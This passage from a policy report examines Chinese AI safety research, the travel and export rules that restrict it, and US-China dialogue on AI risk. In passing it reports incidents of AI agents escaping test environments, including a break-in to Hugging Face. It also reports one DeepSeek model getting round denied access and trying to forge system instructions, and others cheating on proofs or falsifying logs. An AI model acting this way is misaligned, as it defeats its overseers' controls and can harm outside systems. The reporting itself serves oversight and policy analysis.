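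Reward hacking also contributed to OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for similar incidents. The developers described agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged anyone else's computers.

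That may be because nothing of the kind has happened, or because the companies would not say so. Chinese rules require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as is broadly true in the United States. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid of revealing things that could hurt the reputations they are already struggling to build abroad (Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026)).

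The state can make it harder for companies to be open about what their models can do. Zhipu once kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said it included only vulnerabilities already known. It later took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules control how companies disclose such flaws, so Zhipu had to go through the government to show outsiders what its model could do. There is a reasonable case for controlling lists of security holes, but it means outside researchers learn less about a model's hacking abilities.

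### What the risk monitor found

Concordia AI also tests models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform follows 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The first results showed that risk had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year.

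In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in early 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after an overhaul of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The split in May matches companies' incentives. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent embarrasses its developer at once, and developers can prevent this with the same techniques that Chinese companies use on political questions. A model that might resist its operators in some future situation causes no complaints today. But the monitor covers American and Chinese developers together, so the pattern can't be attributed to Chinese regulation. The index can also rise without developers becoming careless, since a more capable model can be more dangerous with the same safeguards.

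### Why companies do less than universities

Universities account for most of the growth in papers, while companies have done less safety work and started later. Three explanations are common, and they lead to different predictions.

If state priorities determine companies' safety work, companies would work on whatever regulators enforce and neglect the rest until the rules change. *China is scared of AI* (Chan 2026) describes those priorities as mainly political and social, including a fear of anything that might set off a mass movement. Up to the summer of 2026, companies' habit of treating safety as a compliance duty fits this prediction well.

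The events of the autumn fit this explanation less well. ByteDance created its department, Tencent published its report and Zhipu staged its release, though no binding rule required them to. They may have been preparing for rules they expected, since TC260 had published its new framework in September and officials were talking about legislation. State priorities explain why nobody required this work a year earlier, but the companies had room to do it without being ordered to, and could presumably have done it then.

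The second explanation is a shortage of computing power. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips. People at the conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind, so companies train their best models mostly on Nvidia hardware that they reach through partners abroad. Their engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. Several of Graylin's contacts blamed the shortage for weak testing and said that the United States would supply more chips if it really cared about safety.

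Testing an agent properly means running it through long tasks many times, on machines that could otherwise be serving customers or training the next model. Universities can publish so much partly because they study models that others have already paid to train.

But a shortage of chips should reduce all of a company's work, not safety research in particular. If a company with 10,000 chips would give 200 of them to safety, the same company with 5,000 could give 100. A company that gives none has decided that its other uses for chips matter more, which may be understandable in a price war. Much useful safety work also needs little computing power. Shanghai AI Laboratory's agent monitor is a small model, and a company needs no chips to publish the result of a test it has already run. ByteDance's promise to its new team suggests that a rich company can find the computing power when it wants to.

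Triolo expects Chinese developers to have more computing power, both at home and abroad, by the end of 2026. That may test whether the shortage has held back safety research. The shortage was a real obstacle if safety teams' share of computing power grows, and mostly an excuse if the new chips all go to training and serving customers.

The third explanation is that engineers and managers think dangerous AI is a long way off. Chan argues that Chinese companies expect AI to start rapidly improving itself much later than American companies do, because they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly. Some insiders told AFP that Chinese AI is not yet sophisticated enough to go rogue. CAICT used similar reasoning when it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories tend to use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system smart enough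 to do human work, and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

This belief would explain why companies neglected loss of control while working on reward hacking, which already costs them money. It would also lead us to expect them to change their minds as their own models improved and agents began to cause trouble, as happened in 2026. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie now talks publicly about the risks of AI that improves itself. But people who think powerful AI is far off can still worry about present risks. Zhang Yaqin, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua, expects fully autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years, yet warns that the threat of chemical and biological misuse has already risen from low to medium and that deception by models is becoming more prominent.

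If Chan is right, export controls may have reduced safety work more by persuading companies that they were too far behind to build anything dangerous than by depriving safety teams of chips. If so, the effect should fade as Chinese models catch up, whether or not Washington changes its policy.

Of the three, the belief that danger was distant seems to fit the timing best, and the lack of any legal duty explains why companies could act on that belief for so long. The computing shortage probably matters most at smaller companies such as Moonshot AI. The changes this autumn may also have a more commercial motive. Chinese laboratories increasingly earn their money abroad, where customers have read about rogue agents and may already distrust Chinese software, so an 81-page safety report is partly a sales document. That would give companies a lasting reason to publish good results and an equally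 strong reason to withhold bad ones.

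## How these conditions affect international talks on AI safety

Chinese rules now affect whether engineers can meet foreign colleagues, what they can tell them, and who can act on their conclusions, often for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company and one at an American company have each seen an AI agent falsify its own logs. Both would benefit from comparing notes, but they would need to be able to meet, and the Chinese engineer would have to know which details can be shared with an outsider. If they concluded that both countries should test for the problem, someone on each side would need the authority to act.

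### Who can travel

Beijing's travel limits rest partly on a published regulation and partly on instructions that only the press has described. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, describes a stricter policy under which some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher could need approval when a more senior manager does not.

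By September the requirement also applied to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list.

| Measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | 2025 | Press report |
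| Approval before foreign travel for some top staff at private AI firms | Reported May 2026 | Anonymous sources |
| Exit bans for people who break technology export rules | In force 15 September 2026 | Published regulation |
| Approval for close relatives of some AI and chip executives | Reported September 2026 | Anonymous sources |

The published regulation is narrower than the reported policy. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 lets the Ministry of Commerce and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Officials said that some people had left the country improperly and then illegally passed technology to foreigners, according to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施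 涉管制技術者難出國門*. Song and Guan's *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) finds no new general requirement for exit approval and concludes that officials may not ban people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. The approval lists that Bloomberg describes, by contrast, cover people who have broken no rule.

The regulation still gives officials a lot of discretion. The Chinese text limits exit bans to between six months and three years for two other groups, including people who commit crimes abroad, but sets no limit for people who endanger technological security. The deciding department must normally give its reasons in writing and explain how to appeal. It need not do so if an explanation could harm national security, so an engineer might first hear of a ban at the airport. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express,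 2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says that outsiders will learn how broadly Beijing applies these powers only from actual cases.

None of these reports mentions safety researchers, and some of them can travel. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a trip by a Concordia AI delegation in October 2026, a month after the regulation took effect. The delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, held meetings in New York and Washington, and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. But Concordia AI does not build frontier models, so its staff know few secrets that Beijing would want to protect. A member of ByteDance's new alignment department who works on unreleased models is much more likely to need approval. If so, foreign meetings will attract Chinese experts on policy and published research,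 while the engineers who have seen the newest agents fail will remain in China.

Many foreigners go to China instead. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes the annual Shanghai conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Concordia AI's safety forum there in July 2026 brought together the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The new exit and entry regulation adds a small burden for hosts, who are responsible for the accuracy of their invitation letters and can be fined for false ones.

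To travel to the United States, Chinese engineers need approval from Beijing and also from American authorities, who scrutinise Chinese researchers more closely than they used to. Either government could therefore be responsible when a Chinese engineer misses a workshop in Berkeley.

### What participants can share

The two engineers could naturally discuss software vulnerabilities, since AI agents in both countries now find them. Z.ai now publishes its findings through state databases, so a foreign partner has reason to ask who else reads them. According to Sheehan, the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. Knowledge of a flaw in hospital software is as useful to an attacker as to the people who repair it. Chinese officials can raise the same objection about the United States, because the National Security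 Agency helps assess American models and also has both offensive and defensive duties.

Accidents raise a different difficulty. Neither China nor the United States has a general national rule requiring companies to tell the public about serious incidents, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several involving their agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI did. Companies have less to gain from silence when they expect the victim to go public. Colville thinks the public can rely less on either companies or victims to disclose accidents in China, where the reports go to the authorities.

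Chinese companies also differ in how much they reveal under the same rules. DeepSeek has written that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub through other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot AI has described crashes during training but not how its agent tends to leave the test environment to look for answers. MiniMax has written about models that cheat on mathematical proofs but not about escapes. In September, Alibaba published a comparison in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment for answers, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. State rules therefore leave companies some choice about what to disclose, and the two engineers could already usefully discuss what DeepSeek has published.

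The newest limit concerns technology itself. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed possible export restrictions with AI companies, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 that companies could not export and 17 that would need a licence. The list was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary rule already in force requires companies to register any export of these technologies beforehand, including transfers that have begun but not finished.

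ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains which models would need a licence under the draft rules. They cover the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures, including safety. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2×10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the first threshold, but four Chinese models already exceed the second. As the draft is worded, a company that built one of the ten safest models in the world might need a licence to send its weights abroad.

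These rules would not stop most of what safety researchers exchange. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that the controls would not cover technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could still use a restricted model over the internet, which is enough for many safety tests. Open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says it would issue almost immediately.

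Problems arise when a foreign tester needs more than a model's answers. To find out when an agent learned to falsify logs, the American engineer might want checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of its training. The draft classifies these as core technology, along with source code and training methods. It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code in some sensitive uses, and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. A Chinese laboratory could build such a tool to test its own defences and then be unable to share it.

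The export and travel rules reinforce each other. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to take particular care with staff who develop AI. An engineer who explains too much at a workshop might therefore break an export rule, which could lead to an exit ban. No published case shows that this has happened, but a cautious legal department could still tell its engineers to decline invitations or discuss only published work.

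The ministry gives safety as a reason for the controls. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a spokesperson cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That explanation fits the items on malicious code, but The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that it fits others badly, because chip designs and the software that links different makes of chip carry little risk of misuse. The draft also covers cases in which a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology, as Meta tried to do when it bought the start-up Manus. Beijing appears to want both to prevent dangerous leaks and to keep valuable technology at home, and the safety exchange suffers mainly from the second aim.

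The US government restricts sharing too. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Chinese researchers could not legally have tested them during those weeks. The US government is also building a classified test of models' hacking abilities, so its officials could not tell their Chinese counterparts exactly what counts as dangerous.

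### Who speaks for China

China created CnAISDA, its self-described AI safety institute, partly to gain entry to the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, which the Biden administration was preparing in 2024. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told Chinese experts that their country could not be considered for an invitation without an institute of its own. Several scientists and policy advisers who cared about safety then urged the government to create one. Parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it, and the result was an association instead of a new agency.

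*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association. Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua, and its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network and puts development before safety, while its English name puts safety first.

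CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a point of contact in China, but unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not test frontier models itself. Some of its members do, though foreigners cannot always judge the quality of those tests. It is also unclear what the association can commit China to. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC, but it is not formally part of the state. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If they are right, the association's role abroad is weak evidence of how much Chinese engineers work on safety.

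Much of the frankest discussion takes place in unofficial dialogues among scientists and former officials. Kelly's *Ahead of Beijing* describes talks on loss of control that an American security institute held in Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit. The participants tested possible frameworks and looked for common ground. Meetings like these can prepare ideas for officials, but nobody present can promise that a government will adopt them.

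Concordia AI's October visit to the United States served a similar purpose. Its staff briefed OpenAI's employees on Chinese safety work, and Maxwell reports that Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that the organisation hosted. The Americans wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies take the risks and whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did. Concordia AI can answer the first question from its own research, but only the Chinese leadership can answer the second. Sheehan describes this as a general problem, since the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and the people in power are often inexperienced at talking to foreigners or unwilling to do so.

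Yaqiu Wang's expectation that Beijing will bring a unified position to the talks is harder to test, but Chinese experts published different proposals around the May summit. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and wanted narrow cooperation on shared risks. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposed a longer list of topics, from terrorist misuse to AI's effect on employment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone.

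These differences concern how to cooperate, and none of the three proposals mentions surveillance or censorship. The limits on studying these subjects in China may explain part of this omission, but they cannot explain all of it, because neither subject is among the topics that American officials have announced for the talks.

China also wants to lead an international institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The UN secretary-general attended, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that the organisation aims to narrow the gap in AI between rich and developing countries. The Commerce Ministry has promised members easier access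 to controlled technology for training, sharing and joint rule-making.

This organisation could spread safety standards along with the models, and countries that cannot build frontier models have good reason to want a say. But its announced purpose is closer to the applied agenda that Chinese plans reward at home. A government that joins to get cheap models may not want to press Beijing on how those models behave. So far the organisation does not replace talks between the two countries that build the most capable systems.

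### Official talks since 2024

Biden administration officials had to push hard to put AI on the leaders' agenda. According to ChinaTalk, a participant in that effort recalled that Beijing was at first unreceptive to the idea, partly because it resented American export controls. Beijing later decided that the world expected the two countries to show leadership, and that it had little to lose by talking.

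The first official dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024. The foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side, with officials from the CAC, the NDRC, and the science and industry ministries. The Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

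Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the collapse of the talks mainly on the choice of participants, who were generalists without technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them. American politics also mattered. A speaker on ChinaTalk said that the Trump administration's first approach was to dismiss AI safety entirely. Beijing was at least open to talking by late 2025, when Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

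Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement but gave no agenda. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

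Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites a Commerce Ministry statement of 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place during the eighth round of trade consultations. Holding it there brought in senior economic officials, but it also put dangerous AI alongside tariffs, and either government might be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

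During Xi's state visit to the United States that week, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the "next round" would follow in November, but American officials called the November meeting the inaugural one, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The number of rounds, if used to measure progress, therefore depends on whether one follows the Chinese or the American account.

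That month, Bessent said each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and the two would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The topics he had listed in September included uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

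Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke, Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, while China's account repeated Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a November report by Voice of America, notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this commitment.

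### Neither government wants to slow down

The talks have so far avoided the question that American researchers put to Concordia AI. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for American laboratories to pace their development, the Trump administration refused, saying that the United States could not slow down because China was not doing so. China then also rejected a coordinated slowdown. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer describes an essay on AI risk by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that discusses some of the existential dangers and indirectly accuses the American laboratories of hypocrisy.

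China has reasons to refuse a pause that do not depend on what its engineers study. It is behind in computing power, and a pause would preserve the American lead. Its open-weight models have also become a source of influence abroad, and about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the company aims to build superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people, and AI that improves itself. Slowing down would therefore disappoint Chinese companies as well as government planners.

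Some Chinese scientists still argue in public for more caution. On 30 September, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance argued in *Study Times*, a newspaper that the Communist Party's training school publishes for officials, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until people can guarantee control over it. Zeng warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. The article appeared within weeks of Beijing's rejection of a coordinated slowdown, so experts have some room to differ from the official line. Zeng criticised "the world" for putting competition before governance, but did not accuse the Chinese government of doing so.

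### How far the domestic agenda limits the talks

A shortage of Chinese safety research does not appear to have been the main obstacle to talks between the US and China. Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese researchers more than doubled their monthly output of frontier safety papers, yet the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks. The dialogue resumed when the two presidents wanted it, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find ways into computer systems.

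Mistrust explains much of the gap. Fudan University's centre for AI governance points to events around the May summit. A US House committee had advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. On the summit's second day, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to come within months of the American frontier. In November, the United States and nine allies signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China. An American proposal to test Chinese models can look to Beijing like another way to find out how far behind they are. Americans have a similar worry about China, and have accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI technology on an industrial scale.

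The United States also lacks an institution that could match a strong Chinese one. Its main model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because the appointee had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In China, the CAC can block a chatbot, but Shanghai AI Laboratory knows more about dangerous capabilities.

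The United States has many more independent safety researchers than China, and charities that fund them, but it has no agency that can combine their knowledge with the power to act. A larger Chinese safety field would therefore not be enough for an effective dialogue. It might not be necessary for a first agreement either, since the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons needed no shared tests.

The domestic agenda matters more once the talks reach testing. Bessent wants to exchange methods for checking models before release. In China, the compulsory checks cover chatbot output, and the CAC, which runs them, has little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials. Sheehan still considers the CAC the best counterpart for this topic because it has authority and its standards committee now works on loss of control. American negotiators who want to hear about deceptive agents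 will also need to meet researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory or the companies. Travel approval and secrecy rules could affect whether the right researchers attend and how much they say.

The claim that domestic conditions in China limit international dialogue on AI safety is partly right, but people who make it often misidentify the mechanism. The rules that most directly affect engineers in these talks concern passports and technology exports, and the state wrote them to protect Chinese industry. They would still apply if every engineer at DeepSeek switched to safety research. A company engineer who made that switch might even become less free to discuss the work abroad, since good safety research often requires access to the newest models.

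### Where the talks can still make progress

Both governments fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks, which gives them a reason to cooperate despite their rivalry. According to RANE, by July the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, so the danger no longer comes from only one country's laboratories. A warning that an escaped agent is attacking banks would be useful to either side, whoever built the agent. It would also help prevent one country from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, as Xiao Qian fears could happen.

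China's reporting rules could help countries share information about AI incidents. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, so Beijing should have information to share, whereas Washington depends more on what companies choose to disclose. But the Trivium discussion cites China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing might withhold information after a major AI incident. An early exchange about a minor incident, such as an agent that crashed its own company's servers, would be a low-stakes way to test whether the channel works.

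Cybersecurity is also the subject on which the two states spy on each other most, which limits how much either will explain. Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological risks may be easier to start with, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain such capabilities. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024, and TC260's framework lists the same dangers. The two sides could compare how they decide that a model is too helpful on these subjects, without exchanging the dangerous test questions.

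Xiao Qian's proposal of parallel exercises fits the present restrictions particularly well. Each country would run the same scenario at home on its own models, and the two would then compare results. For example, an engineer in each country could give an agent a task that creates an incentive to falsify its logs, count how often it does so, and publish the figures. No engineer would need an exit permit, and no model weights would cross a border. Each side would still have to take the other's results on trust unless it could rerun some of the tests over the internet, which the draft export rules would allow.
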